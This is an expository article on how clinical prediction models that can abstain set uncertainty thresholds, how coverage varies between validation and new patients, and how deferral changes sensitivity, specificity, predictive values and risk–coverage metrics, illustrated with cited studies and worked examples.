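# Choosing uncertainty thresholds for clinical models that can abstain

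## How an uncertainty threshold is set and carried to new patients

A clinical prediction model uses patient data, such as a scan, blood results or a questionnaire, to estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one. Most models do this for every patient, but some can abstain, which means they give no prediction for certain patients and leave those cases to a clinician or another test. Researchers also call this deferral, selective prediction or classification with a reject option. The idea predates medical AI by decades. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when a character-recognition system should reject a character instead of guessing.

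To decide when to abstain, a model usually computes an uncertainty score for each patient, which is higher when the prediction is less likely to be reliable, and compares it with a fixed cutoff, the uncertainty threshold. In the notation of *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), the model returns its prediction f(x) for patient x when the score g(x) is at most the threshold τ, and otherwise returns a rejection symbol. Patients with g(x) ≤ τ are retained, and their share of all patients is the coverage. A hospital that lowers τ gets predictions for fewer patients, in the hope that those predictions will be more reliable.

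The uncertainty threshold τ is chosen using one group of patients and then applied to others. The way it is chosen determines what a hospital can still rely on for the new patients.

### The case for a model that can say "I don't know"

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) make the general case for abstention in medicine in *Second opinion needed*. They argue that a model should be able to signal when its output for a patient is unreliable, so that someone gathers more data or takes a second look, much as physicians ask a colleague about an unusual case. Four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models since 2016 had no such mechanism. In one of their examples, a model that locates organs on MRI scans should produce a high uncertainty score for a patient with situs inversus, whose organs are mirror-reversed, and the score would send the scan to a human reader. They also expected uncertainty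 scores to signal when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. Their article is an overview in which they argue from principle, and they report no trial in which abstention improved care.

Later evidence suggests that a capable model does not automatically abstain when it should. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), researchers removed information from medical questions and let a language model decline to answer. Human annotators judged abstention appropriate in about 78% of the cases they labelled. The model abstained in only 13% of the cases where the annotators wanted it to, but they agreed with 71% of the abstentions it did make.

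Abstaining also has drawbacks. *SweetDeep* (2025) describes a wearable device that screens for type 2 diabetes and returns "Don't Know" when the predicted probability is between 42% and 58%. Accuracy was higher when the 27 patients in that band were excluded. The paper says this does not make the model more capable, because it correctly detects fewer patients than it would without abstaining, and those in the band need a blood test.

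### The second number

A classifier for a yes-or-no diagnosis outputs a single number p, the predicted probability of disease. A decision threshold, often 0.5, turns p into a positive or negative call. Deciding whether to make that call or abstain requires a second number, which can be a simple function of p or can use information that p does not contain.

Kompa and colleagues resampled a heart-disease dataset 1,000 times, fitted a simple risk model to each resample and compared the spread of predicted risks for two patients. The first patient had a mean risk of 55% with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, and the second had a mean risk of 65% with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. The first patient is more uncertain if uncertainty is measured by closeness to 50%, but they would flag the second for more information because that patient's predicted risk varies more when the training data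 change.

Two common scores use only p:

- **One minus the highest class probability**: u = 1 − max(p, 1 − p). It runs from 0, when the model assigns all the probability to one class, to 0.5.
- **Entropy**: H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It runs from 0 to about 0.693, again peaking at p = 0.5.

With two classes, both scores depend only on the distance between p and 0.5, so they rank patients identically and a percentile cutoff retains the same people. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, compared scores on five two-class datasets for detecting depression and anxiety, and the results for these two agree to the second decimal on every dataset. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. Both scores are also suited only to a decision threshold of 0.5. If a screening model has a threshold of 0.2,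 a patient at p = 0.21 is just above it but gets a fairly low uncertainty score, while a patient at 0.5 is well above it and gets the highest score possible. A team that moves the decision threshold should measure distance from the new one.

Neural networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers, and then any score computed from p alone will be low as well. Other scores therefore compare several predictions for the same patient. One way to get them is dropout, a technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units. Developers normally use it only in training. If they leave it on at prediction time and run the patient through T times, they get T slightly different probabilities. The other way is an ensemble, in which M copies of the model, each trained from a different random start, give one probability each. Either way, two measures of disagreement are usual:

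- **Variance**: the sum of (pₘ − p̄)² over the members, divided by M − 1, where p̄ is the mean prediction. Its square root is the standard deviation.
- **Mutual information**: MI = H(p̄) − the average of H(pₘ) over the members. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, the second the average entropy of the individual predictions.

If every member outputs 0.6, the two terms are equal and MI is zero, because the case is ambiguous but the members agree on how ambiguous. MI grows when members take different positions. Three invented patients and an ensemble of five make the contrast visible:

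| Patient | Five predictions | Mean | 1 − highest | Entropy | Standard deviation | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.673 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |
| B | 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.673 | 0.237 | 0.101 |
| C | 0.94, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.007 | 0.0004 |

The scores based on the mean prediction rank A and B as equally uncertain, so both would be deferred before C. Mutual information ranks B as the most uncertain and A and C as equal. Researchers often call A's kind of uncertainty aleatoric (noise in the data that more training cases would not remove) and B's epistemic (a gap in what the model has learned). The scores separate the two only roughly. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) use mutual information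 across five models and call it a proxy for the epistemic part.

No uncertainty score is best on every task. Vazhentsev and colleagues rate scores on a scale where 0 means no better than abstaining at random and 1 means deferring the errors first. For predicting death in hospital from clinical notes, dropout variance reached 0.49 and one minus the highest probability reached 0.38. For detecting depression in essays, dropout variance did worse, at 0.37 against 0.53, though the error margins were wide and the dataset had only 557 people. On endoscopy images, *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) reports that ensemble entropy had a slightly larger area under the accuracy–coverage curve than the confidence of a single model, 0.786 against 0.779 when image resolution changed and 0.996 against 0.994 when nothing changed. That gain may or may not justify the extra computation.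 Vazhentsev's group concedes that no score is guaranteed to be high for every wrong prediction, and an error with a low score passes wherever the threshold is set.

### The percentile procedure

Setting and testing a threshold requires three separate groups of patients. Developers train the model on the first group, choose cutoffs on the second (the validation cohort), and measure performance on the third (the test cohort), which they don't use until every cutoff is final. Even a threshold set without using diagnoses needs a separate validation cohort, because a model tends to be more certain about patients it trained on. A cutoff set at a percentile of those patients' uncertainty scores would be too low, and the model would defer too many new patients.

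Developers can divide the data further. In each round of their thyroid study, Sadib and colleagues split 5,000 ultrasound images into 3,000 for training, 400 for deciding when to stop training, 200 for calibration (adjusting the probabilities to match observed frequencies), 400 for choosing thresholds and 1,000 for testing.

With the groups in place, the percentile procedure for an 80% target goes like this:

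1. Run the finished model on every validation patient and compute the uncertainty score.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at the 80th percentile. With 400 validation patients this is the 320th smallest; suppose it equals 0.31.
4. Freeze it. From here on 0.31 is the uncertainty threshold, whatever the new scores look like.
5. Run the model on the test cohort, abstain wherever the score exceeds 0.31, and report the coverage together with performance among the retained patients.

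Suppose the test cohort has 250 patients and 190 of them score at or below the threshold of 0.31. The achieved coverage is 76%, compared with the nominal coverage of 80% that the threshold gave on the validation cohort. Sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values describe those 190 patients and leave out the other 60.

The first three steps do not require a diagnosis, so a hospital can score last month's scans without waiting for biopsies or follow-up. The main limitation is that a percentile fixes how many patients get a prediction but does not determine how many of those predictions are wrong. An 80th-percentile threshold defers one validation patient in five whether the model is good or poor, and the four usual metrics are not guaranteed to improve among the retained patients.

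Developers sometimes state the same idea as a maximum abstention rate. The 42–58% band in *SweetDeep* came from a requirement that the model abstain on at most 10% of patients in cross-validation (repeated splits of the development data). Apart from how its two endpoints are handled, the band is equivalent to an uncertainty threshold of 0.42, with uncertainty measured as one minus the highest probability. Readers also need to check which step a coverage figure describes. Sadib and colleagues use the percentile only for the first step, with coverage targets from 50% to 95%. Images that pass this step can still go to a radiologist if their malignancy probability is intermediate, so the share that receives a recommendation may be well below the target.

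### Cutoffs that use diagnoses

A team that knows the true diagnoses in its validation cohort can base the threshold directly on error. Chow's theory gives the simplest version, which assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong call, 0 to a right call and some value c in between to an abstention. If p is the predicted probability of disease, the expected loss from making a call is 1 − max(p, 1 − p), and the model should abstain exactly when that exceeds c. If a deferral is a tenth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.1, and the team doesn't need to choose a percentile. The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that someone can judge how bad a deferral is relative to an error. Rabanser points out that this judgment is hard in medicine, where a missed disease and an unnecessary follow-up test have such different consequences.

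More often a team sets a target and searches for the cutoff that meets it. De Angeli, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models*, did this for software that codes pathology reports for US cancer registries, several of which require 97% accuracy. They put the cutoff on the highest class probability, so the model abstains when the value is below the cutoff rather than above it. For each of five coding tasks, they tried every value from 0.001 to 0.999 on the validation reports and kept the smallest one that brought accuracy among the retained reports to at least 97%. They then applied these cutoffs unchanged to 441,732 reports from a registry whose data had not been used in development.

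Coverage was not fixed here, and it varied widely between tasks. The baseline model retained over 99% of reports for the easiest task, which has 4 classes, and 24% for tumour histology, which has 639. Accuracy held at 97.7% on the easiest task but fell to between 94.4% and 96.1% on the other four. The researchers had expected some loss at an unfamiliar registry and suggest aiming higher than 97% during development. Meeting an accuracy target on validation data therefore does not guarantee meeting it on new data, just as setting a nominal coverage does not guarantee achieving it.

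The target can be a predictive value. After applying their percentile gate, Sadib and colleagues looked for a low-probability cutoff below which at least 98% of negative calls were correct, and a high-probability cutoff above which at least 95% of positive calls were correct. If no cutoff met a target, the system made no calls of that kind. The target can also be the share of diseased patients caught. In *TRUST* (2026), a study of dismissing low-risk cases in breast screening, the team used 20% of its cases to choose the largest cutoff that still kept 98% or 95% of the cancers, then applied it once to the remaining 80%. In radiotherapy, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (2026) sets a separate uncertainty threshold for each organ, using a curve of how many contours needing revision the model caught in the validation data.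 Developers can also treat the model's mistakes as the condition to detect and pick the threshold that best separates wrong predictions from right ones, for instance by Youden's J.

Thresholds chosen by error rate or sensitivity depend on fewer patients than the size of the cohort suggests. If a model is right for 90% of 400 validation patients, a cutoff chosen by error rate depends on the scores of the 40 patients it got wrong, whereas a percentile uses all 400 scores. If the validation set includes 40 cancers, each accounts for 2.5 percentage points of sensitivity, so the model must detect all 40 to meet a 98% target.

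### Why achieved coverage differs from nominal coverage

In the worked example, the threshold was set to cover 80% of patients but covered 76%. A gap of that size is common even when the two cohorts do not differ, because the 320th of 400 scores is only an estimate of the population's 80th percentile. Another 400 patients from the same clinic would have given a slightly different cutoff.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives an exact formula for the size of this effect. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, and the scores are continuous and drawn independently from one distribution, then coverage on new patients follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 with mean k/(n + 1). Independence can be relaxed to exchangeability, which means that shuffling the validation and new patients together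 would leave their joint distribution unchanged.

Each patient's score can be replaced by the share of the population that scores lower. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores looked like, and the k-th smallest of n evenly spread random numbers has this Beta distribution. The same law therefore holds for any choice of score, including entropy and ensemble variance. Ramos and colleagues work in conformal prediction, a method that outputs sets of possible answers and in which "coverage" means how often the set contains the truth. Its scores involve the diagnosis, but the argument uses only their ranks, so it also applies to a plain percentile of uncertainty scores.

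For an 80% target it gives:

| Validation patients (n) | Cutoff | Mean coverage | Range in 95 of 100 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40th smallest score | 78% | 66–88% |
| 50 | 41st smallest score | 80% | 69–90% |
| 400 | 320th smallest score | 80% | 76–84% |
| 1,000 | 800th smallest score | 80% | 77–82% |

With 50 patients, the choice of which rank counts as the 80th percentile visibly affects coverage. Software that interpolates between the 40th and 41st scores gives coverage of roughly 67 to 89% in new patients. This range narrows slowly as the sample grows. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance for a target coverage c as c(1 − c)/(n + 2), so halving the range takes about four times as many patients. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest that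 about 1,000 is enough for most purposes. With 30 patients and a 90% target, Ramos and colleagues estimate about a 15% chance that coverage falls below 85% and about a 4% chance that it falls below 80%.

These ranges describe coverage over an unlimited stream of new patients, and a real test cohort adds sampling noise. With 250 test patients, the standard deviation of observed coverage is about 2.5 percentage points from the test cohort and 2 from the validation cohort, or a little over 3 combined. A shortfall of 4 points is therefore not unusual.

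The same arithmetic helps in reading small transfer studies. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut, 2026) tested three models that outline liver tumours on CT. The researchers set confidence cutoffs for 70% and 50% coverage on 15 scans from one source and applied them unchanged to 118 scans from another. Two of the models exceeded their coverage targets by 8 to 13 percentage points. The third retained 40.7% against a target of 70%, which the researchers attribute to a marked change in its confidence values between the two sets. They may well be right, but with 15 scans the Beta formula gives a range of 38 to 84% if the cutoff is the 10th score in order of uncertainty, and 45 to 88% if it is the 11th. The two overshoots are well within what chance produces, and even the large shortfall is near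 the edge of it. Coverage figures from a validation set this small cannot show how much of the gap comes from differences between the hospitals and how much from the chance selection of scans.

### Choosing the cutoff on the test cohort

If a team computes the percentile on the test cohort itself, achieved coverage matches nominal coverage by construction, so the result doesn't show what coverage a threshold fixed beforehand would have given. It is worse to try several thresholds on the test cohort and report the one with the best sensitivity or predictive value. Each measured value reflects both true performance and chance, so picking the highest favours thresholds that did well by chance.

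Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured how much accuracy is overstated when a cutoff is chosen and tested on the same people. They treated 44,503 participants from 100 studies as the population, drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of several sizes, and chose the cutoff with the highest Youden's J in each. Simulated studies with 100 participants overstated sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average. Those with 1,000 overstated it by 1.8 points, while specificity stayed within a point of the true value.

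That example involved one cutoff on a questionnaire with 28 possible scores. Searching for an uncertainty threshold and a decision threshold together involves many more combinations, so it would probably overstate performance more at the same sample size. For this reason, *TRUST* applies each threshold to the evaluation cases once and does not adjust it afterwards.

### Recomputing the percentile at a new hospital

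The Beta calculation assumes that new patients resemble the validation cohort. This assumption fails under dataset shift, when the patients or data the model is used on differ from those used to develop it. Coverage at a new hospital then depends on the share of its patients who score below the old threshold. If the hospital's scanner produces noisier images and uncertainty scores rise, a threshold meant to retain 80% of patients might retain half. A larger validation cohort at the original hospital would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of coverage for that hospital's patients.

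The obvious remedy is to score a few hundred of the new hospital's patients and set the threshold at the 80th percentile of their uncertainty scores. This requires no diagnoses and restores coverage, within the sampling error above. Clinicians again see about one patient in five, which matters if the department planned its staffing around that figure.

Resetting the uncertainty threshold does not change the model's probabilities or the decision threshold, and the error rate among the retained patients can still be higher than at the first hospital. Resetting can also do harm. If uncertainty scores rose because the model is less reliable on these patients, deferring more of them was appropriate, and raising the threshold to retain 80% again lets doubtful predictions through.

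Recalculating a percentile cutoff for new patients cannot fix an uncertainty score that no longer separates hard cases from easy ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition* (2026) reports this failure in a model that recognises hand gestures from the electrical activity of forearm muscles. On a second dataset, recorded with a differently placed electrode, the model still did better than chance, but its uncertainty was close to the maximum for all 40 people and had almost no correlation with how well it performed on each (r = 0.047). Keeping only the most certain half of the predictions raised accuracy by 2.6 points. A percentile cutoff would still have kept 50% of the predictions, but it would have chosen them little better than at random.

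A hospital that has diagnoses for its own patients can correct the threshold more thoroughly. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026), researchers used 1,000 labelled blood-cell images from an outside source to recalibrate a conformal predictor, then tested it on another 1,000 from the same source. Its prediction sets contained the true cell type 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% of the time, against targets of 95%, 90% and 80%. An expert can label blood cells by looking at them, but when a diagnosis takes a biopsy or a year of follow-up, a new hospital may have to start with the percentile and collect labels as it goes.

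## What abstention does to sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV

A percentile threshold fixes how many patients a model defers. The effect on measured performance depends on which patients they are. Every patient with a prediction falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are diseased patients whom the model calls positive, and false negatives (FN) are diseased patients whom it calls negative. False positives (FP) are healthy patients whom it calls positive, and true negatives (TN) are healthy patients whom it calls negative. The four usual metrics are ratios of these counts:

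- **Sensitivity** = TP / (TP + FN), the share of diseased patients called positive.
- **Specificity** = TN / (TN + FP), the share of healthy patients called negative.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV)** = TP / (TP + FP), the share of positive calls that are right.
- **Negative predictive value (NPV)** = TN / (TN + FN), the share of negative calls that are right.

Abstention takes patients out of all four groups at once, so any of the ratios can go up or down.

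### One cohort, two uncertainty scores

In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. Without abstention, the model correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 135 of the 900 healthy patients. A team then sets a threshold that defers 300 patients and tries it with two uncertainty scores, X and Y. With either score, the model defers 40 diseased and 260 healthy patients. The scores differ only in which diseased patients the model defers.

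| | No abstention | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients retained | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| True positives | 80 | 55 | 42 |
| False negatives | 20 | 5 | 18 |
| False positives | 135 | 45 | 45 |
| True negatives | 765 | 595 | 595 |
| Sensitivity | 80.0% | 91.7% | 70.0% |
| Specificity | 85.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| PPV | 37.2% | 55.0% | 48.3% |
| NPV | 97.5% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 92.9% | 91.0% |

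With score X, every metric is higher among the retained patients, as developers hope. But the model now detects 55 of the 100 diseased patients, down from 80. It defers 40 diseased patients, 25 of whom it would have classified correctly, and whether those 25 are detected now depends on the clinician or test they go to next.

With score Y, accuracy rises from 84.5% to 91.0% while sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably adopt this score. Accuracy can rise while sensitivity falls because 135 of the model's 155 original errors were false positives. Deferring 90 of those raises accuracy whatever happens to the much smaller group of diseased patients. In that group, the model defers 38 patients it had classified correctly and only 2 it had missed.

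### The retention rule

Abstention raises sensitivity only if the model retains a larger share of its true positives than of its false negatives. Let a be the share of true positives retained and b the share of false negatives retained. Abstention changes the ratio of found to missed patients from TP / FN to aTP / bFN, which multiplies it by a / b. Sensitivity rises when this ratio rises, so a must be greater than b.

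With score X, the model keeps 55 of 80 true positives (68.8%) and 5 of 20 false negatives (25%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a multiplier of 2.75, so the number of patients found per patient missed rises from 4 to 11, and sensitivity rises from 80% to 91.7%. With score Y, the model keeps 52.5% of true positives and 90% of false negatives. The multiplier is 0.58, so the ratio falls from 4 to 2.33, and sensitivity falls to 70%.

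The same argument works for the other metrics, because each compares one group of right calls with one group of wrong calls:

| Metric | Rises only if the model retains | Score X | Score Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | more of the TP than of the FN | 68.8% against 25.0% | 52.5% against 90.0% |
| Specificity | more of the TN than of the FP | 77.8% against 33.3% | 77.8% against 33.3% |
| PPV | more of the TP than of the FP | 68.8% against 33.3% | 52.5% against 33.3% |
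| NPV | more of the TN than of the FN | 77.8% against 25.0% | 77.8% against 90.0% |

False negatives lower both sensitivity and NPV. If a model does not abstain on the diseased patients it misses, both metrics can fall while specificity and PPV improve, as happens with score Y.

The rule depends on rates rather than counts, as the results from *SweetDeep*, the diabetes-screening watch, show. With abstention on 9.5% of participants, its sensitivity rose from 79.7% to 81.1% and its specificity from 84.6% to 87.1%. The percentages *SweetDeep* reports imply that it found 98 of 123 people with diabetes without abstention and 90 with it. It deferred eight people it had correctly identified and only four it had missed, but sensitivity still rose because eight of 98 is a smaller share than four of 25. The gain is fragile, because sensitivity would have slipped to 79.6% if the model had deferred two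 missed patients instead of four.

### Why a missed disease can look certain

A score can behave like Y even when the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose a model gives 500 patients a 4% probability of disease, and 20 of them have it, as predicted. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the model calls all 500 negative. Their uncertainty, measured as one minus the highest class probability, is only 0.04, so the model will retain them under almost any uncertainty threshold, including the 20 it misses. It will instead defer patients with probabilities near 0.5, including many of the diseased patients it would have caught.

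This problem mostly affects rare diseases, where even people who turn out to be ill usually get low predicted probabilities. If a team lowered the decision threshold to 0.05 and measured uncertainty as distance from that threshold, the model would defer the 20 missed patients, but also the 480 healthy ones with the same probability.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition*, found something similar in intensive care. They trained models to detect 25 conditions from patient records and chest X-rays, and used entropy to decide when to abstain. Their main model looked well calibrated overall, with an average gap of about 2 percentage points between its confidence and how often it was right. But the gap averaged 49 points among patients who had the condition in question and 9 points among those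 who did not.

Some of that difference would exist even in a model with perfectly accurate probabilities. The probabilities for the 500 patients are accurate, but the model is 96% confident and wrong about all 20 who are ill. The study's more useful finding is that the larger the gap among patients who had a condition, the worse the model did on that condition as it deferred more people. This held for all three model designs that combined records with X-rays.

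The researchers measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. The main model's AUROC was 0.739 with all patients retained and 0.705 averaged over the range of thresholds, so on average abstention made the model worse at telling the two groups apart. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised this average to 0.764, but the gains varied by condition and were rarely statistically significant. These results come from one intensive-care dataset, and the researchers do not claim they hold for other tasks.

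### Disease prevalence among retained patients

Sensitivity is calculated only from diseased patients and specificity only from healthy ones. PPV and NPV use both groups, so they also depend on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease. Abstention changes the prevalence among the patients the model still classifies whenever it defers diseased and healthy patients at different rates.

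In the worked cohort the model retains 60 of 100 diseased patients (60%) and 640 of 900 healthy ones (71.1%). Prevalence among retained patients is therefore 60/700, or 8.6%, against 10% in the whole cohort and 13.3% among the deferred. The effect on the predictive values follows from writing PPV in terms of prevalence π:

PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

With score X's sensitivity and specificity and the original prevalence of 10%, PPV would be 59.2%. At the actual prevalence of 8.6%, PPV is 55.0%, so the shift in prevalence reduces the gain by about four points. The same shift raises NPV from 99.0% to 99.2%.

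Abstention can change the predictive values just by changing the prevalence among retained patients. If a score defers 60 diseased and 240 healthy patients, chosen at random within each group, the 700 retained patients would include 32 true positives, 8 false negatives, 99 false positives and 561 true negatives. Sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 85%, but PPV falls from 37.2% to 24.4% and NPV rises from 97.5% to 98.6%. A hospital that wants to rule out disease safely might mistake the higher NPV for an improvement in the model, but it rose only because the model deferred a larger share of diseased patients than of healthy ones.

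Deferral rates can differ greatly between classes. In an experiment in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a model with an entropy threshold deferred 20% of all cases but 42.1% of those in rare classes that the researchers had marked as critical. If a disease is easy to recognize and healthy patients vary a lot, the model may instead defer healthy patients more often than sick ones, which raises prevalence and PPV among the retained cases.

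A PPV measured on retained patients applies to patients who pass the same threshold in a population with similar prevalence. If it differs from the PPV of a test that gives everyone a result, the difference may reflect which patients receive a result as well as accuracy.

### Three ways to count the deferred patients

All the percentages so far exclude deferred patients. An analyst can instead count every deferral as an error, so that a deferred diseased patient becomes a false negative and a deferred healthy patient a false positive. Alternatively, the analyst can count the clinician's decision for each deferred patient.

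For the last method, suppose a reviewer has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on the 300 deferred patients. The reviewer finds 36 of the 40 diseased patients, missing 4, and clears 234 of the 260 healthy patients, wrongly flagging 26. Adding these to the model's own results with score X gives 91 true positives, 9 false negatives, 71 false positives and 829 true negatives.

| Deferred patients | Sensitivity, score X | Specificity, score X | PPV, score X | NPV, score X | Sensitivity, score Y |
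|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 91.7% | 93.0% | 55.0% | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| Counted as failures | 55.0% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 93.0% | 42.0% |
| Given the reviewer's result | 91.0% | 92.1% | 56.2% | 98.9% | 78.0% |

The sensitivity of one model with one threshold can be 55%, 91.0% or 91.7%, depending on how deferrals are counted. Leaving them out shows how far to trust the predictions the model does give. Counting them as failures shows what share of positive cases the model detects unaided. Using the reviewer's results for the deferred cases shows what happens to patients.

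#### Leaving deferrals out or counting them as failures

Diagnostic tests had this problem long before machine learning, since a blurred scan or a borderline blood result is also a kind of abstention. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, reviewed 110 articles on methods for handling such results. Many studies drop them, including 40% of those in one survey of coronary CT studies. Dropping patients whose disease is only partly developed leaves the clear-cut cases, which makes the test look more accurate than it is.

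The intention-to-diagnose approach counts inconclusive results as failures, which gives a lower bound on sensitivity and specificity. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that this bound can be a badly biased estimate of accuracy. It understates specificity for a model that defers on purpose, because a healthy patient who goes on to a second blood test has not had a false alarm. Stahlmann and colleagues also describe a suggestion to publish two more numbers alongside the usual ones, in line with guidelines that recommend reporting inconclusive results. One is the test yield, the share of tests that give a positive or negative result, which for a model that abstains is its coverage. The other is the odds ratio of getting no result in diseased versus healthy people. In the worked cohort it is (40/60) / (260/640), or 1.6, so the odds of deferral are higher for diseased patients.

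*Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* gives real figures for both methods. The study covers 300 women with a mass on or near an ovary, 155 of whom had cancer confirmed after surgery. One diagnostic method it tests is the Simple Rules, a checklist of five ultrasound features that suggest cancer and five that suggest a benign mass. The rules gave no answer for 74 women, 51 of whom had cancer.

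| Simple Rules | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 women left out | 79.8% | 95.9% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| 74 women counted as failures | 53.5% | 80.7% | 74.8% | 61.9% |

The checklist's ranking depends on whether abstentions count as failures. It was right for 88.5% of the women who received an answer, slightly above the 87.3% that expert assessment achieved on all 300. Counting the 74 women without an answer as failures lowers its accuracy to 66.7%, the lowest of the five methods in the study.

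The published counts also give a range for the third method. Among all 300 women, expert assessment found 145 of the 155 cancers and missed 10. If the 74 women without an answer from the checklist had gone to the expert, the checklist and expert together would have found between 124 and 134 cancers (80% to 86%), depending on how many of the 10 missed cancers were in the deferred group. This is fewer than the expert found alone because the checklist had confidently classified 21 cancers as benign, and the expert would not have reviewed them.

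#### Counting the clinician's result

Score Y causes the same problem. With the 90% reviewer, the model and reviewer together find 78 diseased patients, two fewer than the model finds without abstaining and twelve fewer than the reviewer would find by seeing everyone. The total is two lower than the model's own because the reviewer catches only 36 of the 40 deferred diseased patients, while the model had called 38 of them correctly.

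Deferral adds detections only if the reviewer's sensitivity on the deferred patients exceeds the model's on those same patients. With score X, the model would have found 25 of the 40, so a reviewer with sensitivity above 62.5% would find more. With score Y, the reviewer would need a sensitivity above 95%.

The assumption of 90% may also be too high, because patients who are hard for the model can be hard for people. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, by Konuk, Welch and colleagues, compared a model with 66 doctors on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, using about 14 doctors' assessments for each examination. Doctors made more errors on the cases where the model was less certain, but their error rate rose more slowly than the model's, and below a certain level of certainty they were more accurate than the model. A reviewer's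 average accuracy on all patients is therefore a poor estimate of their accuracy on deferred cases, which has to be measured on those cases.

### Risk–coverage curves, AURC and AUGRC

Each threshold gives one coverage and one error rate. To compare uncertainty scores across all thresholds, researchers plot a risk–coverage curve, which shows the error rate among retained patients (the selective risk) at each level of coverage. In the worked cohort, score X has a selective risk of 15.5% at full coverage and 7.1% (50 errors in 700 patients) at 70% coverage. Selective risk falls as coverage shrinks if the score is useful, and stays flat if the score is unrelated to errors.

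The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the average selective risk over evenly spaced coverages, so a lower AURC is better.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to how this average weighs errors. At low coverage the model retains very few patients, so one confident error sharply raises the selective risk. They propose a generalized risk, which divides the number of retained errors by the number of all patients instead of retained patients. The area under its curve is the AUGRC. At 70% coverage, score X has a selective risk of 50/700, or about 7.1%, and a generalized risk of 50/1,000, or 5%.

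Ten patients and one error are enough to see the difference. Rank the patients from most to least certain, and average each kind of risk over the ten possible coverages:

| Position of the one error | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (most certain) | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 2nd | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 5th | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 10th (least certain) | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Moving the error from first to second place cuts the AURC by a third. The AUGRC falls by the same 0.01 for every place the error moves down. It also has a direct interpretation. Pick one patient at random, and set the threshold at the uncertainty score of another patient picked at random. The AUGRC is the probability that the first patient is an error the model retains. For large samples it depends on just two quantities:

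AUGRC = (1 − AUROCf) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Here acc is the model's accuracy when it never abstains, and AUROCf is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. At the model's accuracy of 84.5% in this cohort, the formula gives 0.078 for a score that ranks patients at random and 0.012 for one that ranks them perfectly.

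The choice between AURC and AUGRC affects which method ranks best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one case AURC favoured a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking of errors because its competitor had made a few very confident mistakes. The images behind those mistakes were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Medical labels contain errors too, so AURC could penalise a model for disagreeing with a mistaken diagnosis. Confident errors may deserve extra weight in medicine because nobody reviews them, and AUGRC does give them more weight than hesitant errors, but without the steep rise at the top of the ranking.

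AURC and AUGRC don't distinguish a missed disease from a false alarm if every error counts as 1. Suppose a third score, Z, also retains 60 diseased and 640 healthy patients in the worked cohort, with 18 false negatives and 32 false positives. Scores X and Z then both make 50 errors in 700 patients, so they share a point on both kinds of curve, but sensitivity is 91.7% with X and 70% with Z. If their error totals match at every coverage, the two scores will have identical AURC and identical AUGRC.

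The problem is worst for rare diseases, because most errors are then false positives, which dominate the average. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) and Traub's group both note that accuracy is often unsuitable when one class is much larger than the other, and call for measures that allow other ways of scoring errors. If a missed disease counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the retained errors total 95 for score X and 212 for score Z.

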